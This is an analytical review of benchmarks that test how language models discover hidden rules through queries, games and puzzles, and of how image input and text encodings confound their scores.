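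A query game should also be impossible to solve without queries. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked this with 46 puzzles, each a strange short story with a hidden explanation. None of six models solved any of them from the story alone. With 20 turns for yes-or-no questions and attempted answers, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4% and Qwen3-max 4.3%. Questions helped, although the interactive version also allowed several attempts at the answer, which the direct version did not.

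### Black boxes and the value of choosing experiments

A black-box test extends the query game beyond yes-or-no answers. The model sends inputs to a hidden function and sees the outputs. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Oracle benchmark, whose 96 black boxes include programs, logic circuits, moving objects, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in simple games. In most tasks, the model explores for a fixed number of turns and then predicts the outputs for new inputs. It never has to state the rule, so no judge has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

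Yin and colleagues first gave 32 models and settings an easy entrance test, which 19 passed. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, scored above 70% on most of the easy tasks with ten exploration turns, but around 40% on most of the hard ones.

A further experiment compared two conditions to test whether models adapt their queries to what they learn. In one, three models working on circuits and ciphers saw each answer immediately. In the other, the same models had to choose all their queries before seeing any answers. A player who adapts should do better with immediate answers, but the scores barely differed.

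On one circuit built around "exclusive or", o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time in both conditions, and it got every test question wrong. Queries with only one input on can't distinguish "A or B" from "A or B but not both", because the two rules give different outputs only when both inputs are on.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the models could not optimise their strategies. This is convincing for that circuit. Across the whole experiment, though, the scores could also be equal because ten well-spread queries were about as good as ten adaptive ones, or because the models failed to use the better evidence they had collected. The study includes no statistical analysis that would help distinguish these explanations.

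*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) compares letting a model choose experiments with giving it data. The experiments mainly used GPT-4o, now an old model, and three types of hidden system: programs that process lists, formal languages, and an equation from economics. A formal language is a set of allowed strings. One such language allows some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs, so ABCC belongs to it and ABBCC does not.

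When given only random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten. A Bayesian program, which updates the probability of each candidate rule, kept improving up to 100 examples. When GPT-4o could add its own queries to ten initial examples, it improved steadily on all three systems.

Geng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's queries had simply produced better data. They gave the finished data to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which did worse than the copy that had chosen the queries. Llama 3.3 70B gained little from GPT-4o's data and did better with its own experiments. For the Bayesian program, GPT-4o's queries were not generally more informative than random examples.

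So the advantage came partly from the process of running the experiments. But the active model also wrote down its analysis as it went along, and the fresh copy received the data without these notes. Analysis alone made a clear difference on the list programs, where GPT-4o scored 50.8 when it analysed the data before querying and 43.4 when it queried without comment. A fairer comparison would let the fresh copy reason about the same data at the same points. The benefit of choosing one's own experiments may also vary between models, as suggested by the earlier result that o1-mini did better with another model's tests.

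### The identifiability objection

If every player gathers different evidence, two players can finish with different rules that each fit what that player saw. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) consider this a basic flaw in tests of free exploration. When several rules fit the evidence, a success doesn't show that the player found the intended rule. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) makes a similar point about ARC-AGI-3, where a player can complete a level without ruling out competing explanations.

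Zheng and colleagues therefore fix the evidence. In their benchmark, HERO'S JOURNEY, the model reads accounts of earlier adventures and then has to defeat a new guardian. The right weapon or procedure depends on the guardian's class and role. Suppose the accounts say only this:

- A ranger who is a prophet requires a large red weapon.
- A captain who is a chirurgeon requires a short purple one.

The class might determine the size and the role might determine the colour, or the reverse, or either the class or the role might determine both. To distinguish these possibilities, the accounts need to include guardians that share a class but differ in role, and guardians that share a role but differ in class.

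The condition is easy to see when the two attributes add up. Let the weapon's size be

size = f(class) + g(role).

If a ranger-prophet needs size 4, a ranger-berserker size 3 and a merchant-prophet size 3, then a merchant-berserker must need 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. The three known pairs share members, so the unknown contributions cancel. To determine every combination, the known pairs must link all classes and roles into a connected network. For example, two pairs with nothing in common would leave the other combinations undetermined.

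Even with connected evidence, a solver can identify the rule only if it assumes the right type of rule. For example, the three observations above also fit a special exception for merchant-berserkers. Fixed demonstrations remove much, but not all, of the ambiguity.

### Attribute rules, procedural rules and copying

HERO'S JOURNEY has four tasks about attributes, where the model infers which item to buy, and four about procedures, where it infers which extra steps to take and when. In one procedural task, the guardian's class determines whether the hero performs a ritual or drinks a potion, and the role determines whether the hero does so before or after buying the weapon.

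The model has enough moves to try every option, so success alone would prove little. Zheng and colleagues multiply the success rate by an efficiency score. If trying everything would take n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

This gives 1 for the first attempt and 0 for the last. With five options, success on the third attempt gives 0.17 (the paper's own example has 0.42, which doesn't follow from the formula). They also ask the model to state the rule, and another model grades the answer. Averaged over the four tasks of each type, the results were:

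| | Attributes: acting | Attributes: stating the rule | Procedures: acting | Procedures: stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Seven people | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

On attributes, the two best models acted about as efficiently as people but were much worse at stating the rule. On procedures, people were far ahead in both efficiency and stating the rule. The human figures are rough because only seven people took part and they played one version of each task. They also lost points by mistyping names and going to the wrong places, even when they knew the rule.

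Prompting methods narrowed the gap for attributes, but none reliably improved the procedural scores. When Qwen3.5-27B refined its hypotheses against counterexamples, its score on one attribute task rose from 0.42 to 0.87.

The gap between acting and stating could mean that models know rules they can't express, or that they succeed without the rule. Zheng and colleagues tested this by varying the number of demonstrations given to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. If a model infers the rule, its score should rise until the demonstrations are sufficient to identify the rule and then level off. This happened in several tasks. But in an attribute task where the class determines which property the role controls, the score peaked while the evidence was incomplete, and it followed the chance of picking the right item by copying one from the demonstrations.

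A model can fail to identify a rule even when the rule is identifiable. Fixed evidence makes a success easier to interpret, but researchers need another control to distinguish inference from copying.

### What designers of free exploration can reply

Designers can answer, as Battleday and colleagues do about fixed puzzles, that finding decisive evidence is part of the ability they want to measure. A player who stops while two rules still fit the evidence has explored poorly. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) describes HERO'S JOURNEY and similar tests as largely passive because the designers fix the evidence in advance. Its own agents can design probes before they must decide.

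What free exploration does need is enough available evidence. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) proves that suitable queries will identify a hidden program, if programs that behave identically count as the same. The argument starts from a probability for each candidate. Suppose the true program starts at p, and the learner always picks a query for which no answer has a probability above 2^(−γ), where γ is a positive number. Each answer then multiplies the true program's probability by at least 2^γ. A probability can't exceed 1, so the learner can ask at most

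log₂(1/p) / γ

such queries before it runs out of useful ones. With eight equally likely rules and queries that always split the remaining rules in half, p is 1/8, γ is 1, and three queries are enough.

The result assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that the learner can ask the query it needs. The second assumption often fails in games because the player may be unable to reach the decisive position. DiG-bench's sandbox and WitnessBench's choice of levels help with this. Designers can also test predictions on new inputs, as Yin and colleagues do.

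These replies are good answers to the charge that free exploration measures nothing definite, but they don't establish that a winner has found the designer's exact rule. A win shows that the player understood the rule well enough for the situations it encountered. Testing the player in new situations can show how far that understanding extends.

### Text adventures, simulated science and altered laws

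Interactive fiction offers a much richer world than a query game. TextQuests, a 2025 benchmark, uses classic text adventures in which the player types commands and reads descriptions of what happens. The puzzles require exploration and long plans, but they also draw on everyday knowledge. A player who finds a lamp and a dark cellar, for example, already has a good idea of what to do. The games are decades old and players have published solutions, so a language model may succeed partly by reproducing answers from its training data.

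The rules in Li and colleagues' Learn2Play Bench often contradict everyday knowledge, so relying on that knowledge can hinder agents. Agents could learn a rule from experience but still struggle to build a good strategy around it. Some also learned more slowly in games where the visible situation changes between attempts.

Simulated science raises the same problem with expert knowledge, which is why Battleday and colleagues object to DiscoveryWorld, where an agent carries out research projects in a virtual world. PhysGym addresses it by varying how much background information the agent receives about a physics problem. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench as a set of 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. The agent chooses experiments and has to recover a hidden equation.

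NewtonBench alters familiar laws to keep agents from answering by recall. Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. If the force is 8 units at distance 1, both 8/r² and 8/r³ fit the measurement. At distance 2, 8/r² predicts 2 units and 8/r³ predicts 1. An agent that recognises "gravity" and measures at only one distance will wrongly give the textbook law.

When a physical law is altered, remembering its exact form no longer helps an agent, but much of its other knowledge still does. An agent that expects force to depend on some power of distance only needs to find the exponent, which is far easier than searching all possible equations. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) goes further and removes subject-specific names, so an agent has to learn from experiments in a sandbox whose causes and effects the researchers know.

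The effect of names seems to depend on the task. Replacing the fantasy vocabulary of HERO'S JOURNEY with nonsense syllables barely affected GPT-5.4-mini and slightly helped Qwen3.5-27B on attributes, probably because the rules had no connection to the words' meanings. Fan and colleagues instead rewrote abstract games as problems in fields such as healthcare and transport, keeping the logic the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost six to eight percentage points at each difficulty level and Claude 4.5 lost one to four, so meaningful words can distract a model as well as help it.

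Scoring simulated science also brings back the identifiability problem. NewtonBench mainly checks whether the agent's equation is equivalent to the hidden one. *Model Discovery Agent* instead scores forecasts for experiments the agent has not seen. For small pendulum swings, an equation with the angle x predicts nearly the same motion as one with sin x. An equivalence test would reject one of them, while a forecast test would accept both unless it included a large swing.

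## How image input confounds a test of reasoning

The benchmarks in the last two sections present their games as text. When a game or puzzle appears as a picture, the solver has to identify the objects and their positions before it can look for a rule. People do this perceptual step so easily that they may not notice it, but a vision-language model can fail at it and still give a confident answer.

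### From a misread image to a wrong rule

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ARC-style puzzle in which a green figure occupies the top-left corner of a five-by-five grid. A block of three blue cells and one yellow cell occupies the bottom-right corner. The position of the yellow cell determines how far the figure turns, and the block disappears from the output. In the puzzle's first example, the figure makes a half turn, so its corner of the grid changes from 000 / 330 / 003 to 300 / 033 / 000, where 3 is green and 0 is the background.

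One model described the green cells in the second example as staying in place while everything else turned into background, but the green cells had moved. The rule "keep the green cells and erase the rest" was sensible given that misreading. In another attempt, a model read the grids correctly but reasoned badly, concluding that the green cells should stay put because the yellow cell was in line 4. Scoring only the final grids would mark both attempts wrong without distinguishing the misreading from the reasoning error.

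The puzzle has three example pairs and a test input, which makes seven images. If a solver reads each image correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it reads all seven correctly with probability p⁷:

| Chance of reading one image correctly | Chance of reading all seven correctly |
|---|---|
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 98% | 87% |
| 99% | 93% |

A solver that reasons perfectly but reads only 90% of images correctly would score below 50%, and a much weaker reasoner could beat it. For example, a solver that reads 98% of images correctly would read every image correctly in 87% of puzzles. If it solved only 60% of those puzzles, it would score 0.87 × 0.60, or 52%.

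Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that confuses two colours may misread every image in one puzzle and none in the next. If the solver in the first row always misread either all seven images or none, it would read them all correctly 90% of the time instead of 48%. Some misreadings are also harmless, because the misread cell is irrelevant to the rule or because the solver notices that one example contradicts the others.

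A game can require many more images, since the display may change after every action. At 99% accuracy per image, a player would get through 50 images without a misreading only 61% of the time. The player can often look again and recover, but this is harder when the rules are hidden. If a wall seems to have moved, a player who doesn't yet know that walls never move might conclude that they can, instead of dismissing it as a misreading.

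### Describing each image separately

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the failure on such puzzles comes from perception. Their study, released in December 2025 and published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, compares two ways of running the same tasks. In the usual one-stage test, a model receives all the images and answers. In the two-stage pipeline, a model first describes each image in ordinary language, and the solver then receives all the images with their descriptions and answers.

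The describing model receives only one image at a time. If it received an input together with its output, it could write "the figure has made a half turn" and reveal part of the rule. The instructions direct it to features that people notice easily, such as objects, shapes and colours.

The researchers used three datasets:

- Mini-ARC has the format of ARC, with smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler transformations.
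- Bongard-LOGO shows one set of drawings that share a concept and another set that lack it, and the model has to classify new drawings.
- ACRE shows six scenes with various objects and a board that lights up, stays dark or is in a state the evidence doesn't settle. The model then predicts the board's state in four new scenes.

The solver was GPT-4o for the first two and LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model, for ACRE. In a further test, a stronger model wrote the descriptions and the original solver did the rest.

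| Success rate | Mini-ARC | Bongard-LOGO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with images only | 8.05% | 62% | 22% |
| Solver with its own descriptions | 20.13% | 73% | 34.5% |
| Solver with a stronger model's descriptions | 31.54% (o1), 32.89% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 80% (o1) | 82.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Stronger model alone, images only | 52.03% (o1), 34.22% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 78% (o1) | 93% (GPT-4o) |

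The solvers' own descriptions raised their success by 11 to 12.5 percentage points. On ACRE, descriptions from a stronger model helped far more. GPT-4o alone scored 71 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 alone, and giving LLaVA-1.5 GPT-4o's descriptions narrowed that gap by 60.5 points. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning that ACRE requires once it had good descriptions of the scenes.

The results on Mini-ARC are less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions closed 95% of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude, but o1's descriptions closed only 53% of the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 saw Mini-ARC during training, because it did far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Mini-ARC but worse than Claude on ARC-AGI. But o1 may instead have been better at reasoning about these puzzles, which would mean that perception accounts for only about half of the gap between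 GPT-4o and o1. The results are consistent with both explanations.

### What the sorted errors reveal

To find out where the failures began, the researchers read the models' written reasoning on a random sample of tasks. They divided each solution into four steps: reading the examples, inferring the rule, reading the test input and applying the rule. They then assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Combining the two reading steps and the two reasoning steps gives these counts:

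| | Mini-ARC, 50 tasks | Bongard-LOGO, 100 tasks | ACRE, 50 tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors, images only | 39 | 32 | 32 | 103 |
| Perception errors, own descriptions | 24 | 13 | 25 | 62 |
| Reasoning errors, images only | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Reasoning errors, own descriptions | 13 | 14 | 7 | 34 |

With images only, 103 of the 120 failures, or 86%, began with a misreading. (Wang and colleagues give a figure of about 80%.) Perfect perception would not necessarily have prevented all 103. Adding descriptions reduced perception errors by 41 but total failures by only 24, because reasoning errors rose by 17.

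The sorting rule assigns a failure to perception whenever a model misreads an example, whether or not the model could have found the hidden rule. Descriptions can remove the misreading and reveal a reasoning failure behind it, without making the model reason worse. The first count therefore overstates how much perception alone was holding the models back.

The same effect is clearer on ACRE. With GPT-4o's descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 made no perception errors in the sample, and its failures fell from 32 to 9. All nine were failures to infer the rule, compared with seven of the 32 before.

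The sorting also depends on judgement, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, and a reader has to decide whether a false statement about a grid is a misreading or a later mistake.

### Other explanations for the gains

Wang and colleagues overstate their case in arguing that any improvement must come from better perception when the same model writes the descriptions and solves the task. The pipeline changes several things at once, so the improvement could have other causes.

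Since the solver received both images and descriptions, the combination might have helped more than the descriptions themselves. A comparison with descriptions alone showed that most of the gain came from the text. On Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o scored 62% with images, 70% with descriptions alone and 73% with both. On ACRE, the corresponding figures for LLaVA-1.5 were 22%, 32% and 34.5%.

A model that writes a paragraph about each of seven images still does much more computation before answering than one that goes straight to the puzzle. A fairer comparison would have the one-stage solver write as much, for instance by asking it to describe all the images and then solve the puzzle in one request.

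*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) makes this concern more serious. It compares questions given as text with the same questions given as pictures of text. It attributes the lower scores on pictures to what it calls reasoning collapse, in which models are much less likely to reason step by step when the input is visual. Training on images paired with reasoning a model had produced from text narrowed the gap substantially. If something similar happens with puzzles, descriptions might help partly by prompting the model to reason at length. Image input would still be a confound, but less of its effect would come from misreading.

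Describing the images can also do part of the abstraction for the solver. Suppose the hidden concept in a Bongard-LOGO task is "contains a triangle", and a model describes each positive drawing separately, writing "triangle" each time. The solver then only has to find a repeated word, instead of picking out the relevant feature from a set of lines. Describing images separately prevents the model from comparing them, but the model can still choose the features that the rule uses. The published prompt for Mini-ARC includes a request for "any additional patterns" and a statement that the observations should help other models find transformation rules.

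In that prompt, 0 is the background, different values stand for different colours, and the sample description uses "value 3" instead of "green". The describer may therefore have received the grid as numbers, perhaps with the image. If so, the Mini-ARC gain is weaker evidence about reading pictures than the gains on the other two datasets.

The sample also shows that the descriptions could be unreliable. It places a pair of green cells in the first row when they belong in the second. It gives the position of the yellow cell, on which the whole rule depends, as (3,4), which is correct only if the column comes first, but elsewhere it gives the row first. A better description might have produced a larger gain, so the same-model results could also understate the effect of perception.

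The age of the models limits the result more than any of this. The study includes o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only as describers and as strong solvers working alone. It doesn't test whether either would gain from its own descriptions, and it doesn't sort their errors, because the researchers didn't have the models' full reasoning. The low scores that prompted the study have also largely disappeared. In September 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6 at 98.5% on the original ARC and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Even for older scores, the argument applies only when the model worked from images. A model that receives ARC's grids as numbers can't misread an image, although it may have trouble with the numbers.

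So the experiments are good evidence that perception was a large confound for GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 on these datasets, but they don't establish its exact size, even for those models.

### Games with text and image versions

Collections of games that come in both text and image versions offer a broader comparison. Of three such collections, one adds an image to the text, while the other two replace the text with an image. All three give the player the rules, so they test reading, planning and memory more than discovery.

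*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) used six existing games, including the notoriously hard dungeon game NetHack and a version of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. In the text condition, the model read descriptions such as "a wall 5 steps ahead". In the image condition, it received the same descriptions plus a picture of the current state, so a model that ignored the picture would still have had all the information from the text condition.

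The published averages are not directly comparable, because the text average includes TextWorld, a game with no images. Removing TextWorld leaves the following average progress on the five shared games:

| Model | Text | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 22.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9% | 8.4% |
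| GPT-4o mini | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6% | 14.9% |

Five of the seven models did worse with the picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed level. Its published average rises from 21.0% to 25.8%, but the text average includes a zero for TextWorld, because Google's interface rejected that game's prompts as unsafe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, especially in a simple navigation game, where its score rose from 68% to 82%. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that its training on computer use may have helped.

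Because the models still had the text, missing information alone can't explain a drop in scores. The picture must have distracted them or led them to act on something they misread. To check whether unfamiliar graphics were to blame, the researchers redrew Crafter, a survival game, with three-dimensional Minecraft models, which are common online. With the new graphics, Claude's progress fell from 37% to 25%, and five of the other six models also scored lower. This is evidence against unfamiliar graphics as the cause, but it doesn't identify the actual cause.

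Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *KORGym*, went further and replaced the text. Six of their games exist in both forms. On average, models did better with text, but the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested in both forms, varied widely:

| Game | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Square Addition | 76% | 2% |
| Wordle | 65% | 85% |
| Map Simulation | 10% | 26% |
| Bubble Ball Sorting | 95% | 90% |
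| Circle the Cat | 25% | 15% |
| Sokoban | 10% | 10% |

Across all six games, Gemini averaged 47% with text and 38% with images. Square Addition, in which the player works out the values of symbols and adds up columns, accounts for the whole difference. On the other five games, Gemini averaged 41% with text and 45% with images. One misread symbol can make a system of sums impossible to solve, which may explain why Gemini scored so much lower on Square Addition with images.

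Some of the smaller differences could be chance. Shi and colleagues ran each game with several turns, such as Wordle, 20 times, so Gemini's improvement with images on Wordle amounts to four more wins. GPT-4o fell from 40% with text to 15% with images on the same game. The effect of using images therefore seems to depend on both the model and the game.

For grid-based games, *lmgame-Bench* (2025) replaces the screenshot with a table of objects and coordinates, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". The table comes directly from the program that runs the game, so it can't contain the misreadings that another model's description might. *lmgame-Bench* tested the table separately from a memory module, which stores recent moves and advice written by the model o3. The games include Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and 2048, in which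 the player merges numbered tiles.

| Model | Sokoban, screenshot | Sokoban, text table | 2048, screenshot | 2048, text table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 117.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 6.0 | 120.5 | 117.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.7 | 114.2 | 115.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 73.3 |

Each figure is an average score over three runs. In Sokoban, the text table made a large difference to the two models that could already score a little from screenshots, but none to GPT-4o. This fits the product of factors from the first section, in which better reading can't help a player whose chance of planning correctly is close to zero.

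In the game 2048, GPT-4o's score rose only from 70.4 to 73.3 with the table, but it rose to 107.0 with the memory module and ordinary screenshots. Image input was therefore not its main problem, though someone who had seen only the low screenshot score might have blamed it. Switching from screenshots to text mattered less for *Super Mario Bros.* and a courtroom game, where the text came from o3's descriptions of the screen.

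### Results from 2026

Researchers have continued to compare text and images on newer models, though mostly fairly small ones. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, on step-by-step spatial puzzles. The model solved about 10% with text. Adding the pictures that human participants had seen reduced this to 2.8%, with the greatest loss on the easier puzzles. The text-only version of the model did about as well as the vision-language version did with text, so the picture caused the drop, not a general weakness of models built to accept images.

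As in BALROG, adding a picture to the same text made the newer model perform worse. According to the study, the model had particular trouble connecting the picture with the grid's numbering.

Training can apparently remove the harm. *StudentSim* (2026) trained small models to imitate chess students. A text-only model scored 0.536 on the main measure, and a matched vision-language model that also received a picture of the board scored 0.537 but took about twice the resources to train. The text already specified the position completely, so the picture could add little. The model may have learned either to use the picture or to ignore it.

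*VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested vision-language models on questions given as text and on the same questions shown as pictures of text. Most models did worse on the pictures, by varying amounts, and neither larger size nor better reasoning on text reliably prevented the loss.

None of these studies repeats the two-stage test on a leading model from late 2026, and other evidence about such models is mixed. In April, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) noted that models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still couldn't reliably tell the time. But by June, Claude Fable 5 had apparently finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* from images alone, according to a social media post by the researcher Seth Karten (2026).

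Finishing a long game suggests that a model can read its screens well enough to keep going. It can finish despite misreading some screens, because a *Pokémon* player who walks into a wall can try another direction. The game's rules are also widely documented, which helped the model interpret what it saw. It would not have that help in a hidden-rule game.

The confound has probably shrunk for the strongest models, but no standard correction converts an image score into a reasoning score. The same picture helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. Replacing text with images wiped out almost all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in one game and did not lower it in another. A researcher has to run the same model on both the text and image versions of a game to measure how much images matter. Even then, the result depends on how the researcher writes the text version.

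## How the choice of text encoding changes the score

A tester can write the same game state in text as a grid of numbers, a board of characters, a list of objects or a single line, and a model may read one encoding much better than another. The encodings also differ in how much the model must do to identify the objects and their positions.

### Three meanings of removing vision

A designer who wants to take vision out of a test could do any of the following:

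- **Replace pixels with characters.** The model no longer has to tell colours apart or find edges, but the board still has rows and columns.
- **Replace the two-dimensional layout with a line.** Nothing on the board is above or below anything else.
- **Drop puzzles that rely on human visual habits**, such as treating a patch of touching cells as one object or noticing that a pattern is symmetrical.

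Existing tests combine these changes differently:

| | Pixels | Two-dimensional layout | Reliance on visual habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles as number grids | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| 1D-ARC, which puts ARC-style rules on one-dimensional grids | Removed | Removed | Partly kept |
| WitnessBench | Removed | Kept | Reduced, since a legend explains the symbols |
| DiG-bench | Removed | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |

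Battleday and colleagues want all three changes. They describe the ARC-AGI-3 games as deliberately grounded in human spatial and visual priors, with simpler underlying abstract concepts than those in DiG-bench. If they are right, writing an ARC-AGI-3 game as numbers removes only part of its visual difficulty, because the player still has to work out which numbers belong together.

Number grids can remain hard in this way. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, a set of fairly simple ARC-like puzzles organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The models received every grid as bracketed rows. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5%. It scored 83.3% on puzzles about centres, but only 36.3% on "same/different" and 33.3% on counting, which require the solver to pick out objects and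 compare them.

Failure to group cells into objects can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored 77.0% on completing shapes and 69.7% on extracting objects. Counting and comparing also add reasoning steps.

### One board written four ways

Suppose a board has four rows and five columns. It contains a player, a key, a goal and a wall with a gap in it. As a number array, the form ARC uses, it might look like this:

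```
[[0,1,2,0,0],[0,0,2,0,3],[0,0,0,0,0],[0,0,2,0,4]]
```

As a character board with a legend:

```
.P#..
..#.K
.....
..#.G
P player   # wall   K key   G goal   . empty
```

As an object list, with rows and columns counted from zero:

```
board: 4 rows, 5 columns
player (0,1)   key (1,4)   goal (3,4)
wall (0,2) (1,2) (3,2)
```

And as a single string:

```
.P#....#.K.......#.G
```

All four contain the same positions, but they leave different work to the model:

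| Encoding | What the model must reconstruct |
|---|---|
| Number array | What each number stands for, which cells touch vertically, and which cells form one object |
| Character board | Which cells touch vertically, and that the # cells form a wall with a gap |
| Object list | The empty space: that the gap is at (2,2), and that a route runs through it |
| Single string | The width of the board, what the symbols mean, and then everything the character board leaves out |

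The object list is the easiest to read because the designer has already decided what counts as an object, but that decision can reveal part of the answer. For example, a player who reads "key" rather than "3" will look for something to unlock.

The string doesn't even show the shape of the board, since twenty characters could be four rows of five, five rows of four or two rows of ten. The player could work out the shape by pressing a key that moves the P five characters along, but that adds one more thing to discover. DiG-bench strings don't usually have this problem, because they aren't flattened pictures. In game P-21, for example, the barrier and the goal lie along the line itself.

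### Why vertical neighbours are hard to find

If a board has W columns and the tester writes it row by row, the cell in row r and column c comes at position

rW + c,

counting from zero. Its right-hand neighbour is at the next position, but the cell below it is W positions later. That is 5 positions on the small board and 64 on a 64×64 board. Separators can increase the distance further. The blogger anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, notes that digits which touch in a large ARC grid may be 60 tokens apart.

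A language model can link any two tokens in its context, however far apart, but to find the neighbour it must identify which of many similar tokens is exactly one row away. Tokenisation can make this harder. A tokeniser might turn the run of seven dots in the string above into a single token, and the model would need the number of cells that token covers to line up anything after it.

In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) looked for such errors by asking a model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe grids from five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without solving them. When they wrote each row as a label followed by an unbroken run of digits, the model put one dot at Q11 instead of P11, one column too far right. When they wrote the grid out by columns, it put dots at B1 and S1 instead of B2 and S2, each one row too high.

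In both cases the model got the labelled coordinate right and made its mistake in the direction where it had to count digits. With JSON, a standard data format that uses brackets and commas, as in the number array above, the model located the scored features perfectly in four of the five puzzles.

JSON averaged 86.0 on Wen and colleagues' accuracy scale, ahead of the column format at 78.3 and space-separated rows at 73.5. Without the fifth puzzle, a large mosaic, space-separated rows would come second. The researchers also ran one image format twice, and its score on the mosaic changed from −33 to 45 (scores can be negative because the scale penalises invented features). With that much variation, an eight-point lead over five puzzles is weak evidence that JSON is the better format, although the off-by-one errors are still informative.

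Spaces don't help with every task. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), models searched for words in a grid of letters. Removing the spaces between letters sharply lowered accuracy, because the tokeniser grouped letters into small chunks that often cut across the words. Neither listing each letter with its row and column nor asking for step-by-step reasoning significantly improved accuracy. On another task in the same study, models did significantly better without spaces.

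Changing the reading direction can help too. According to anokas, letting older models such as GPT-4 try ARC puzzles both row by row and column by column could as much as double their success. Some of that gain may have come from having a second attempt, and anokas expected the gain to shrink with better models.

*Dwarf Fortress and Claude's ASCII Art Blindness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude became extremely confused by a character map that included colour codes, and that a simpler map without them didn't work very well either.

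### The enlarged-grid test

An early experiment showed how much the size of a text grid could affect a model's score. In December 2024, anokas took 39 ARC puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved on the first try and enlarged them by duplicating every row and column. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles, though a person would see the same pictures at twice the scale.

Ordinary variation between runs can't explain most of this drop. In an earlier evaluation, o1-mini had solved 57 puzzles, and it then solved these 39 (68%) a second time. At that rate, it should have solved about 27 of the 39 again.

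Ordinary puzzles showed a similar pattern. Models before o3 did well on small puzzles but struggled once the example grids contained more than 512 cells in total, and o3 raised this limit to perhaps 4,096. Human success rates didn't depend on size. Since most ARC puzzles have around 1,000 cells, a model that learned to handle grids of that size would suddenly solve many more of them, even if it had become no better at finding rules.

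The post's title attributes such failures to perception, but anokas acknowledges that o1-mini may have misunderstood the enlarged puzzle or failed to write out the right answer, and the experiment can't separate the two. The enlarged answer also has four times as many cells, and a single mistake makes it wrong. In a game, the player replies with a key press, which removes most of the difficulty of writing an answer but not the difficulty of reading the grid. One 64×64 game frame has 4,096 cells, as many as all the example grids combined at o3's apparent limit.

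The result is now mainly of historical interest, because current models solve nearly all of the original ARC. It is still a useful warning that a text-only test built on character grids can measure how well a model handles its input format.

### The WitnessBench observation test

Ning and colleagues tested the effect of encoding on much newer models in a real hidden-rule game. The WitnessBench engine produces both a 64×64 frame and a character board for each state. The researchers ran the 17 private games with the character board and again with the raw frame, keeping the rest of the harness the same.

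They scored the results with relative human action efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions a model used with a human reference count. The figures below cover the first five levels of each game. Each is the mean of five runs, with the standard deviation after it:

| Model | Character board | Raw 64×64 grid | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30.6 ± 2.0 | 30.3 ± 4.9 | 99% |
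| Opus 4.8 | 22.8 ± 4.3 | 11.0 ± 2.8 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 ± 4.0 | 8.7 ± 2.9 | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 ± 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 16% |

The raw grid hardly changed Opus 5's score, while the other three models lost between half and five-sixths of theirs. The rules and levels were identical, so testing only on the raw grid would have greatly exaggerated the difference in discovery ability between Opus 5 and the rest.

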